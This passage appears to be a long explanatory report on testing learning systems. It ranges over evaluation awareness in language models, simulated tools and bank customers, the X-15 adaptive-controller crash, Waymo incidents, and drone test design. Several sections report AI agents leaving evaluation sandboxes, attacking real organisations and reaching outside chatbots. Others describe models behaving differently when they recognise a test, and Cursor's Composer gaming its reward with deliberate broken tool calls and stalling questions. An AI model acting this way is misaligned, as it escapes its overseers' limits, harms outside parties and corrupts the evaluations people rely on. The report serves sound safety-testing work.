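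Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open models to look for awareness of being tested that the models' outputs didn't mention. The classifiers distinguished test prompts from real ones better than chance, but their score for a given prompt hardly predicted whether the model's output would mention a test (all rank correlations were below 0.19). It is therefore unclear whether the classifiers detected unstated awareness or some other difference between the two sets of prompts.

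Testing such methods requires cases where the right answer is known. Donnelly and colleagues created such cases by training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, and none reliably predicted the sign. The model used the sign in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 5% of its answers to HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Telling the model in its instructions that it was being tested raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%. This suggests that the model recognised the exam format far more readily than the purpose of a safety test.

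### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test and still behave as it does in real use, in which case the test will be accurate. But suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it takes for tests and 4% of all others. A test that it always recognises will show a misbehaviour rate of 1%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its rate in real use will be 3.85%.

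To measure this effect, researchers must change the model's belief about whether it is being tested while keeping the task the same. Donnelly and colleagues review several attempts. Schoen and colleagues (2025) added and removed passages about evaluation in models' reasoning, which changed how often the models took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' internal activity to strengthen or weaken their awareness of being tested. Safety-related behaviour shifted, but the size and even the direction of the shift depended on the model. Knecht and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of open models using a method similar to Schoen's and found small effects at most. The coding audits by Kissane and colleagues are consistent with Knecht's result, since making the audits more realistic did not significantly change how often models cheated.

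Some of the disagreement may come from treating all tests as alike. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compares the belief that a prompt tests capabilities with the belief that it tests safety, using 52 prompts from a safety benchmark and 50 continuations for each. Refusals were 21.9 percentage points less common under the capabilities framing. A model that tries to do well would be expected to behave this way, because an answer that scores well on a capabilities test would score badly on a safety test. However, the difference depended heavily on some of the prompts, and was only 4.6 points without the 21 most influential ones.

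*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on experiments with 37 open models, argues that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured. The evidence supports this, since awareness can change behaviour in ways that depend on the model and on the test's apparent purpose. No single correction would therefore turn a test score into the rate of a behaviour in deployment. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on the alignment of one of Anthropic's models because the model's outputs so often mentioned being in a test.

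### Simulated tools

To test an agent that edits files and searches databases, testers need a system that responds to its commands. Running an unreleased model on live systems can cause the harm they want to forecast, but rebuilding the exact state of every file and service is often impossible.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model write what each tool would have returned. The team tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.5, then unreleased, continued sessions that GPT-5.4 had started, while a second copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. To measure realism, the team showed a judge model the opening of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. A judge that cannot tell them apart will pick the simulated ending half the time.

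At first, it picked the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the model that imitated the tools four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that an identical command gets an identical response, including any network failure that occurred at the time
- a copy of the code as it stood at that moment, in which it can run commands
- a searchable collection of past commands and responses
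- access to network services for reading but not for writing.

With all four, the judge picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. This judge could no longer tell the difference, but a difference may remain. The judge was also based on GPT-5.4, so it may have had the same blind spots as the model that imitated the tools. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original session helps less when the new model acts very differently from the old one. New kinds of failure are likely to occur in those cases.

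A stronger check compares the simulated rates of misbehaviour with the real ones. When GPT-5.4 reran its own sessions, its rates were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real rates. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more often in most categories, but the study does not compare this forecast with what GPT-5.5 did after release.

### Simulated customers at a bank

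Recorded users cannot respond to a new reply, so testing a whole conversation requires simulated users. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) compared recorded and simulated users at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank whose customer-service agents help people with their payment cards. A program called Snowglobe plays the customers, each with an aim and a writing style, and generates the responses from the agents' tools. Two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes Snowglobe.

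The team compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of an agent that Nubank had already used. Automated graders scored both sets on five kinds of failure. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in the middle, and its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ones. This is weak evidence, because a random ranking of four versions would do at least as well one time in six. A simpler simulator, in which a language model played the customer without Snowglobe's planning, ranked the best version last.

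The simulated customers wrote much more than real ones. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89% of real conversations, but in only 22% of simulated ones. Seven of the bank's experts read 100 conversations with the tool calls removed and correctly judged whether the customer was real in 77 of them. An agent that copes well with long explanations may do worse with a customer who types three words, and these simulations would seldom test that.

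Nubank then used simulation to choose between five versions of a new agent with a wider range of tasks. The chosen version passed customers to human staff unnecessarily in 16% of simulated conversations, compared with 22.4% for the first version. In a live trial, customers using the new agent were 4.9 percentage points more likely to finish without asking for a person than those using the old one, and they were much more satisfied. The trial does not show whether simulation picked the best of the five versions, because the other four never went live.

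The same limitation applies to a later search, which tested 29 set-ups, mostly with open models, in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. But the search did show that the most promising model failed to look up information properly in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model then in use. The team revised the model's instructions before a live trial, in which the share of customers who finished without help from a person rose by 8.8 percentage points and satisfaction did not change significantly. Alcobaça and colleagues stress that the made-up tool responses leave the bank's own systems untested, including their delays and any lasting changes that the agent makes to records.

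### An adaptive tutor and its students

Nubank's agents stayed the same within each version, but LEA, a tutoring program at Abertay University in Scotland, adapts to each student. It estimates the student's effort, capacity and motivation, then adjusts its questions and hints. The developers' paper, *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (Rumble, Zarrin and colleagues, 2026), compares an earlier simulation with the program's first use in a class.

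The simulation covered more than 14,000 interactions with six types of artificial student. A language model judged how well the tutor adapted its feedback and gave it an average score of 0.807 out of 1, just above the target of 0.8. In the class, only three of the eight students who answered a survey agreed that the tutor adapted appropriately when they said they were unsure. One student described pasting the tutor's text back to it to get to the next step, and two found its encouragement disconnected from the conversation.

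The two results are not on the same scale, and three out of eight is compatible with a true share anywhere between about 9% and 76%. Still, there is good reason to expect the simulation to be too favourable. Rumble and colleagues point out that the artificial students' mental states came from the same family of formulas that the tutor uses to estimate them. For example, the tutor's estimate of mental effort depends heavily on the share of correct answers among the last four. If an artificial student's effort follows the same rule, the estimate is bound to be about right. A real student can be completely lost and still give four acceptable answers by pasting in the tutor's words, and the tutor would then rate the work as too easy.

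The tutor had adapted less well to artificial students with little prior knowledge, but the average simulated results hid this warning. The simulation was also sometimes too harsh. It scored the match between quiz questions and the course at 0.751, below the target, yet all eight real students thought the questions matched well. Two of them reported that the quiz repeated questions, a fault the simulation had missed.

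### Systems that adapt over weeks

None of these comparisons follows an adaptive system for long. Five of LEA's eight students used it only once or twice, and each Nubank conversation is separate. Deployment simulation tests one reply at a time. Williams and colleagues saw no clear improvement when they simulated more turns in early experiments, but they were predicting misbehaviour in ordinary conversations, not the effects of months of stored memory.

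Suppose an assistant writes a false note about its user in one session in 200 and never deletes it. After 60 sessions, about 26% of users will have at least one false note. A test that starts with an empty memory will miss all the mistakes these notes cause. Starting with real users' notes only partly solves this, because the previous model wrote them and the new one may make different mistakes.

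Some harms also come from many replies that are each acceptable on their own. OpenAI's category for emotional reliance covers replies that encourage a harmful dependence on the assistant, but the grader labels only the last reply in each conversation. It could therefore pass every reply in a long series that, taken together, made someone dependent. Users also change how they use the assistant. They learn what it is good at, bring it different problems and check its work less often, and these changes don't appear in a recording of last month's conversations.

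A simulator can run for weeks of simulated time, as Emergence World did, but its results must be checked against real data. For an assistant, that would be records of the same people over many sessions. WildChat is little help because about two-thirds of the conversations Sheahan and Carroll sampled from it contain at most two user messages. They call for public datasets of long, multi-session conversations that include tool use.

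## Failures that testing missed, and a release that testing stopped

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane with an adaptive controller broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Engineers had tested the controller in a simulator, and pilots had already flown with it 64 times. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

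### How the X-15 set its gain

A B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to 45,000 feet and released it. The plane then climbed to the edge of space and glided back, all in about 12 minutes. Its tail surfaces steered it well in dense air and hardly at all in thin air, so no single gain suited the whole flight. The gain here is the number of degrees the surfaces move for each degree per second of unwanted rotation. In two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gain. The third had the MH-96, a controller that set its own. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how it worked:

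1. A simple formula converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation.
2. The controller multiplied the difference between the desired and actual rates by the gain, and moved the surfaces accordingly.
3. A filter measured how strongly the control signal was swinging at the frequencies where instability would first appear.
4. While the swings stayed below a fixed level, the controller raised the gain. When they grew past that level, it lowered the gain.

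This method needed no measurements of the surrounding air, but it found the limit of stability by approaching it. It also depended on the filter to pick out a real oscillation. Turbulence, electrical noise and busy stick movements could produce similar signals, which lowered the gain when the plane needed it. Large, slow commands could saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation from the filter, so the gain rose beyond the stable range.

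The surfaces could move no faster than 26 degrees a second, so at half a cycle a second they could follow a swing of up to about 8 degrees to either side. When the controller commanded a larger swing, the surfaces lagged by up to a quarter of a cycle, and late corrections can sustain or amplify an oscillation. At the same gain, a small oscillation could therefore die out while a large one continued.

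### Warnings before the accident

The X-15 simulator included a cockpit, the real control electronics, and a full-size working copy of the cables and actuators. It revealed faults that earlier flights of a similar controller on an F-101 fighter had not shown. The X-15's linkages had more slack than the F-101's, so the gain could climb too high while nothing moved, and the pilot's controls then shook when movement began. The engineers slowed the faster actuators and changed how the gain fell, which mostly stopped the shaking.

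In the simulator, the tail surfaces also reached their speed limit during a large roll command. NASA recognised that this could cause a loss of control in some conditions, because the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll. If pitch used up all their movement, none was left for roll. This happened on two flights, and the plane briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

The pilots still preferred the adaptive plane for flights out of the atmosphere, because it damped re-entry oscillations earlier. Its adaptation also hid faults, so a smooth flight was poor evidence that the controller was undamaged. Ten electronic failures occurred over the 65 flights. The pilots noticed one, and maintenance technicians found eight that had not affected performance.

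### Flight 3-65

The last flight carried a new experiment in a wingtip pod, a moving probe driven by a commercial motor. The probe had flown on an X-15 before, but only at lower altitudes. According to NASA (2015), the motor contained a high-voltage part the designers did not know about, and electricity arced from it in thin air. Management did not require tests at simulated altitude for equipment it did not consider critical to flight.

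Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give a timed account of what followed.

| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | The motor begins to arc at about 90,000 feet and disturbs the plane's electrical system |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports warning lights for the computer and instruments |
| 1 min 33 s | He begins a planned rocking of the wings, which goes too far, and the nose starts to drift to the right |
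| 2 min 21 s | He reports that he has lost the pitch and roll dampers |
| 2 min 58 s | He switches to manual control of the thrusters |
| 3 min 46 s | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3 min 54 s | He reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The plane leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The controller starts driving the surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed |
| 4 min 47 s | The plane begins to break up |

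Adams had switched his main attitude instrument to a rarely used mode, and his responses suggest he read it as if it were in its normal mode. Ground controllers saw signs of trouble but kept telling him he was on course. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the plane would very likely have been recoverable if the controllers had abandoned the mission. They attribute the final break-up to the loads from the oscillating surfaces, which would probably have stayed still if Adams had switched off the adaptive controller.

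### Simulating the accident afterwards

Four decades later, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the plane and its controller. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the run. The simulated plane's nose drifted about 15 degrees to the right, as in the real flight. The plane then left its path near the top of the climb, went into a spinning dive, and developed the same kind of oscillation.

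Two events in the simulation did not match the real flight. The wings did not rock too far, and the plane never recovered from its spin. Dydek and colleagues explain that Adams used spin-recovery techniques outside their controller's scope. Their simulation also replaced the pilot with a simple formula, so it could not reproduce a pilot misreading an instrument. They limited how far the surfaces could move but describe no limit on how fast, which was central to the oscillation in NASA's account. The match is therefore good evidence that losing much of one surface's effect could produce a similar accident, but weaker evidence that the real accident happened that way.

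The team then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, and the simulated plane completed its flight despite the same failure. They concluded that with modern controllers, all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely. That conclusion goes well beyond their evidence of one simulated failure on one planned route, especially since they had designed the new controller to handle a loss of control effectiveness.

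A better flight simulator would not have revealed the arcing unless someone had already known about the high-voltage part. Running the motor in a vacuum chamber would have tested for the arcing more directly. Simulated flights with a pilot, a failed computer and the unusual display mode might have exposed the confusion over the instrument.

The oscillation is harder to classify because the engineers already knew that the controller tended to oscillate near its maximum gain and had accepted this as harmless by itself. NASA quotes Jeb Orr, one of the accident's reviewers, as saying that designers who rely only on simulation today "may not have found this case". He recommends describing-function analysis, an older method that calculates how a part with limits, such as the tail actuator, changes a sine wave of a given size. Engineers can then solve for the sizes and frequencies at which an oscillation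 sustains itself. A simulated flight reveals such an oscillation only if something disturbs the plane strongly enough while the gain is high. A longer test would have caught the instability in Rohrs's controller, which drifted slowly under a steady disturbance, but catching the X-15's oscillation required a harsher test.

### A neural controller on an F-15

NASA later tested adaptation to simulated damage in flight. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes flights of a modified F-15 fighter whose controller included a neural network that adapted in the air. To simulate damage, the team froze a stabilator (a movable tail surface) in some tests, and in others altered the signals to the canards (small surfaces ahead of the wings) to make the aircraft less stable. Pilots flew with the network's adaptation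 on and off so the team could compare the two.

In his summary, Bosworth reports that the system generally behaved as predicted. The network's weights moved in the right direction, and neither turbulence nor sensor noise harmed the learning. The only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs.

With the altered canard signals, the aircraft was less unstable than the simulation had predicted, because the real aircraft was more stable than its aerodynamic model. This error made the flight safer but weakened the test, since a network that copes with a mild failure may not cope with the severe one the team meant to create. The team therefore prepared a software change to make the simulated damage worse.

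The frozen stabilator caused a more serious problem. Adaptation introduced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections arrive late and enlarge the motion they are meant to stop. Bosworth links this to an interaction between the pilot's adaptation and the system's. The pilot learns how the aircraft responds while the network is changing that response, so each has to adapt to the other's changes.

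*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, reports that in these earlier flights the network showed potential to improve performance when the damage reduced stability, but gave little or no improvement when a control surface failed. A simulation with a fixed formula for the pilot could have shown that the weights moved in the right direction, but it would have left out the pilot's changing reactions, which were part of the interaction that caused the trouble. Simulated flights with real pilots would have been a fairer test, though a pilot on the ground may react less sharply than one in a damaged aircraft.

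NASA used a similar approach to test the adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket. In 2013, it flew an F/A-18 fighter along more than 100 rocket-like trajectories, both normal and extreme, with software that made the aircraft pitch as slowly as the rocket would. The controller's design reflects lessons from the X-15. A conventional controller handles most of the control, and the adaptive part raises the gain when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude or lowers it when unwanted oscillations appear.

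### School buses and dark traffic lights

Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but crash rates do not capture every failure. In December 2025, the company filed a recall with the US road-safety regulator because its cars had passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 such incidents since the start of the school year. Several happened after a software update that Waymo had meant to fix the problem. Waymo said nobody had been hurt.

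A stopped school bus is a known scenario, and American drivers all learn the rule for it. But a simulator test that included one and counted only collisions would pass a car that illegally creeps past the bus when no child is crossing. Testers have to score whether the car obeys the rule, and vary the bus's position, the traffic around it and when its lights come on. The incidents after the update also suggest that the variations used to check the fix were too few or too easy.

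The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused a different kind of failure. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm its choice. The outage produced so many requests at once that the workers fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

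Waymo had therefore prepared for a dark traffic signal, but not well enough for thousands of them at the same time. Suppose ten workers each answer two requests a minute. Together they can answer 20, so if 40 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait ten minutes for an answer. A simulator that tests one car at a time, with a worker always free to answer, cannot produce this queue, however realistic its streets are. The test has to include the whole fleet and the people who support it. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

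### Test agents on real systems

Testing AI agents can itself cause harm. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July. In August, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation would score them.

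Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

The agents in these incidents could act outside the simulation, so a more realistic simulated target would not have prevented the incidents. What was missing was a test of the barrier around the simulation. A developer can check that barrier before an evaluation starts and use a separate system to monitor for activity outside it. OpenAI identified its agents only after the victim had announced the attack, which suggests that its monitoring was too slow or in the wrong place.

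Both companies changed their testing and training afterwards. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. But on 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other work in which its most capable models use tools.

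A contained test can still reveal the same tendency. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported on 28 September that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. As with Petri's scores, the difference between the models is more informative than either rate. The institute measured this difference without putting a real organisation at risk.

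### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release it to the public in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

Here, testing changed a decision before the public could use the model. It is harder to judge whether the decision was right, because OpenAI withheld the model and there is no record of public use to show whether the tests were too strict. The decision also came after two months of incidents with other models, which gave the company reasons beyond these tests to be careful.

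OpenAI could learn more by running the same tests on GPT-6 Astra, which already has a record in real use. If Astra exceeded its authorised limits almost as often as GPT-6.1 in the tests but rarely in use, the tests would probably overstate the risk from GPT-6.1 as well. If Astra did much better than GPT-6.1 in the tests and still caused incidents in use, the case for shelving GPT-6.1 would be stronger.

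### Selection, hindsight and avoided failures

The three X-15s made 199 flights, 65 of them with the adaptive controller, and only one flight was fatal. If every flight had carried the same risk, the chance that the fatal one would use the adaptive controller was 65 in 199, or about a third. The fact that it did is therefore weak evidence that the adaptive plane was more dangerous than the other two. The evidence against the controller comes from what it did in the last 17 seconds before the plane began to break up.

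The number of incidents disclosed also depends on how carefully people look for them. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded the cars that passed them, so a district without cameras might have had as many incidents and reported none. An AI company that searches its logs carefully will have more incidents to disclose than one that doesn't, so the number of disclosures is a poor way to compare companies unless they search equally hard.

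Investigators also have the benefit of hindsight, as Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) acknowledge of their own work in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*. They could choose a failure that led to a crash, whereas the engineers of 1967 would have had to pick it out from thousands of other possible failures. The ground controllers' decision to continue also looks worse in retrospect. To judge it fairly, an investigator would need to know how often the same warning lights came on during flights that ended safely.

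Failures that testing prevents are the hardest to count. NASA recorded the faults that the X-15 simulator revealed before the first flight, but nobody knows how many of them would have led to an accident. A developer can get a partial measure by deliberately adding faults to a system and counting how many the tests catch. If the tests catch 45 out of 50, they are probably good at finding faults of those kinds. But developers can only add faults they have thought of, and the engineers who approved the X-15's probe did not know that its motor had a high-voltage part.

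## How to run a test programme for a system that keeps learning

The X-15's managers did not consider the probe critical to flight, so they let it fly without a test at simulated altitude. Every test programme starts with decisions like this about what could cause harm and in which conditions. Mistakes in these decisions are hard to correct because nobody runs the tests that would reveal them.

In this invented example, a company wants to deliver parcels by drone. Each drone's controller adjusts its parameters in flight and keeps the changes for the next flight, until a technician restores the factory settings after 1,000 flights. The company will accept at most one serious failure in 10,000 flights.

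### Conditions, harms and limits

The team first states the operating domain, for example parcels up to 2 kg, wind up to 10 m/s and no ice. Because the system keeps learning, the team also has to state what data it may learn from and how long it may learn before a reset.

Next, the team lists the harms it will measure. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 criteria that Waymo reviews before it releases a new version of its driving software. Besides collisions, they cover breaking road rules and stopping in the wrong place. Waymo published these criteria months before its cars passed stopped school buses and blocked streets during a power cut. The right criterion is therefore not enough if its tests leave out the situations that matter.

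The team then sets its limits before it has any results. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes limits on the overall rate of harm from limits for particular scenarios. The drone needs both, because an overall limit of one crash in 10,000 flights would let it crash every time it visits a rooftop that it flies to once in 10,000 flights. At Waymo, the specialists in charge of each method propose targets, and a safety board approves them before each evaluation. Favarò and colleagues do not publish them, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the targets are. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on how to show that a car is ready.

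### The simulator and its environments

The team checks that the simulator is accurate for the quantities the test limits depend on, such as where the drone lands and how close it comes to walls. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo has checked its simulator by running the same software in simulation and on a test track, and repeated this each time before it started driverless operation. For a learning drone, the team also needs to compare how the learned parameters change in simulation and in reality. It can do this by flying a real drone for 200 flights and repeating them in the simulator. If the parameters drift in different directions, the simulated flights will test controllers that real drones don't develop.

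The environments should range from steady to chaotic, since each can reveal different faults.

| Environment | Example for the drone | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | The same breeze for 1,000 flights | Slow drift of the parameters, as in Rohrs's controller |
| Drifting | Rotors that wear out over months | Learning that lags behind the change |
| Shocked | A sudden gust, or a damaged rotor | Overshooting and slow recovery |
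| Chaotic | Turbulence behind tall buildings | Rare failures that a few runs would miss |

The order of conditions also matters. Baker and colleagues tested learning systems over two kinds of lifetime. In one, each task came in a single long block. In the other, the same amount of experience was split into shorter blocks, with every task coming back three times in shuffled order. For the drone, the first would be a windy winter followed by a calm summer, and the second a year of mixed weather. Of the 18 configurations, 13 met the threshold for carrying skills over to a new task, but only three met the one for keeping old skills, which was strict because it allowed no forgetting on average. Still, a drone that has adapted well to winter may fly worse in calm air than it did when new.

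The team runs each environment with many seeds. With only 15, it has a 21% chance of missing a fault that appears in one lifetime in ten.

### How many flights the drone needs

Suppose first that the controller is frozen. By the rule of three, 30,000 simulated flights without a serious failure put the simulated failure rate below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. If the real rate may be five times the simulated one, keeping the real rate below 1 in 10,000 requires a simulated rate below 1 in 50,000, and showing that takes 150,000 flights without a serious failure. The factor of five would have to come from comparing common events, such as hard landings, in simulation and reality, and no such factor can correct for a kind of failure that the simulator cannot produce.

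The team also decides beforehand what to do if a flight fails. A plan that allows one failure needs about 47,400 flights instead of 30,000. If the team plans for 30,000 and extends the test to 47,400 only after a failure, a drone with a failure rate exactly at the limit will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

If the controller learns during the flights, running one drone for all 30,000 would mostly test it in states it never reaches in use, because the company resets its drones after 1,000 flights. The team therefore simulates lifetimes of 1,000 flights, each starting from factory settings and ending early if there is a serious failure. Thirty lifetimes without a failure put the chance of failure below about 1 in 10 per lifetime, or an average of about 1 in 10,000 per flight.

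The total is still 30,000 flights, but the result now limits only the average failure rate over a lifetime. Suppose the drones never fail in their first 900 flights, and then parameter drift raises their failure rate to 1 in 1,000 for the last 100. Their average is almost exactly 1 in 10,000, although the oldest drones fail ten times as often as the limit allows. To show that the last 100 flights also meet the limit, the team needs 30,000 of these late flights, which takes 300 lifetimes.

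| What the team wants to show | Flights if simulated and real rates are equal | Flights if the real rate may be five times higher |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen controller meets the limit | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| A learning controller meets it on average | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| A learning controller meets it in its last 100 flights | 300,000 | 1,500,000 |

The team could save time by flying 30 drones to their 900th flight, making ten copies of each, and flying only the copies for the last 100 flights. This would take 57,000 flights instead of 300,000, but each set of ten copies would share the same first 900 flights, so the test would cover only 30 separate histories instead of 300. If one history in 50 produces a dangerous controller, a test with 30 histories will miss it 55% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a test with 300.

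Extra computers speed up testing less than they would with a frozen controller. If each flight lasts ten minutes, a lifetime of about 1,000 flights contains a week of flying. The team cannot split that week between computers because each flight starts with what the drone learned on the previous one.

### What to record in a learning test

The team needs to test the system while it learns and also test frozen copies saved along the way. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues did both in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), using language-model agents that saved notes from harmless tasks while the models' weights stayed fixed. With a fixed set of these notes, GPT-4o carried out 50% of the harmful requests in a web-browsing test, up from 37% without them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose from 17% to 23%. The share rose for all seven models on all three sets of tests.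 Replacing the notes with other instructions of the same length left the rates close to their original levels, so the content of the notes seems to be the cause. The notes described how to get tasks done, and Zhao and colleagues think this made the agents more inclined to act.

In one experiment, agents added notes to their memory as they worked and were tested every 20 steps. They began carrying out more harmful requests early on, and none of the models returned to its original level. A test of frozen agents with empty memories would have missed this effect. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes an agent whose safety stayed stable and then suddenly collapsed in the 60th round, so the agent would have passed a 50-round learning test. A learning test should therefore last as long as the system will learn between resets.

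For each disturbance, such as a gust, the team records:

- performance before the disturbance, including its normal variation
- the worst performance during it
- the recovery time, measured to a fixed standard
- behaviour after the disturbance has passed
- the learned parameters or stored notes throughout
- the spread of all these across seeds, including the worst run.

Recovery time is hard to measure. Baker and colleagues tried to measure whether systems recovered faster as they gained experience, but the measure failed because some systems never returned to their earlier performance and, for others, noise hid the moment when they did. The drone team could define recovery as staying within 20 cm of the planned path for ten seconds, and allow each run two minutes. It should separately count the runs that don't recover in that time. If eight runs out of ten recover in 15 seconds and two don't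 recover, an average of 15 seconds leaves out the two failures, which are the most important result.

A learned correction can do harm once its cause has gone. Suppose the drone has learned to lean against a steady wind that accelerates it at 2 m/s², and then flies into the shelter of a building. If its next update is five seconds away, the correction will accelerate it at 2 m/s² in the other direction until then, which would carry it 25 m if nothing opposed it. The controller's ordinary feedback should prevent most of this drift, but the team can measure how much only if the test continues after the wind drops.

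### Freezing the system or bounding it

Testing takes the least work if the system stops learning before release. Waymo follows this pattern, approving a specified configuration of hardware and software in each review. However, a frozen system cannot adapt to conditions its developers did not prepare it for. Its failure rate can also rise even though it no longer learns, for example as a drone's rotors wear out.

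Another approach is to let the system learn but limit what it can do. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed as a safe way to try out new controllers, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A high-performance controller, which may be learning, normally flies the drone. A simple, well-tested controller is the backup, and a monitor decides which one is in charge. *GURU* (2026) mentions uses in aircraft and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends the design for vehicles and robots that use large AI models.

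The monitor must switch control to the backup while the backup can still prevent a crash. Suppose the drone flies at 10 m/s towards a wall, the switch takes half a second, and the backup brakes at 4 m/s². The drone travels 5 m before braking and 12.5 m while braking, so the monitor must switch at least 17.5 m from the wall. With a heavy parcel the backup may brake at only 2 m/s², which raises the distance to 30 m. A monitor that always assumes a heavy parcel will switch a lightly loaded drone to the backup 12.5 m too early, which may make narrow streets unusable.

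Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, reduce this drawback by working out the safe region for the current conditions and choosing between several backup controllers. They point out that safety filters, an alternative design, can cause chattering, where commands switch rapidly back and forth.

Because the monitor and the backup do not learn, the team can test them as a frozen system. The tests should cover more than the current learning controller's behaviour, because later versions may approach walls at different speeds and angles. A search program like the one for ACAS X can replace the controller and search for conditions that make the backup fail. If a thorough search finds none, that is evidence that the backup will also work with later versions of the controller.

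The backup also needs its own sensors and power supply as far as possible, because one faulty motor on the X-15 disturbed both the computer and the instruments. The design works only if there is a safe action to fall back on. A drone can hover or land, and a monitor can stop an AI agent from deleting a file, but the monitor can stop a false statement only if it can detect that the statement is false.

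### Retesting every update

A third approach is to let the system change freely and test each new version. The software company Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains the model on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Before release, each version has to pass automated tests for regressions, meaning tasks it does worse than before. In live comparisons, the share of edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

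Composer also learned two ways to exploit its reward. The developers had been discarding any training example in which the model called a software tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, which avoided a penalty. The developers then started counting these calls as failures. Later, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. The developers saw during monitoring that the rate of edits was falling, and changed the reward.

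The drone could develop a similar fault if its engineers paired the learning controller with a backup and discarded the data from every flight in which the backup took over. Nothing in its training would then teach the learning controller to avoid takeovers.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared upgrading a simulated robot arm with and without checks, over six rounds of upgrades with 15 seeds. When every upgrade was installed without checks, the robot succeeded at 72.9% of its tasks, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With checks, it succeeded at 67.4%, which is 5.5 percentage points lower, and no activation was unsafe. Rolling back to the old version worked in only 79.8% of the cases where an upgrade went wrong after activation, so a team can't assume that it will work. The same researchers designed the faults and the checks, which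 may have made the faults easier to catch.

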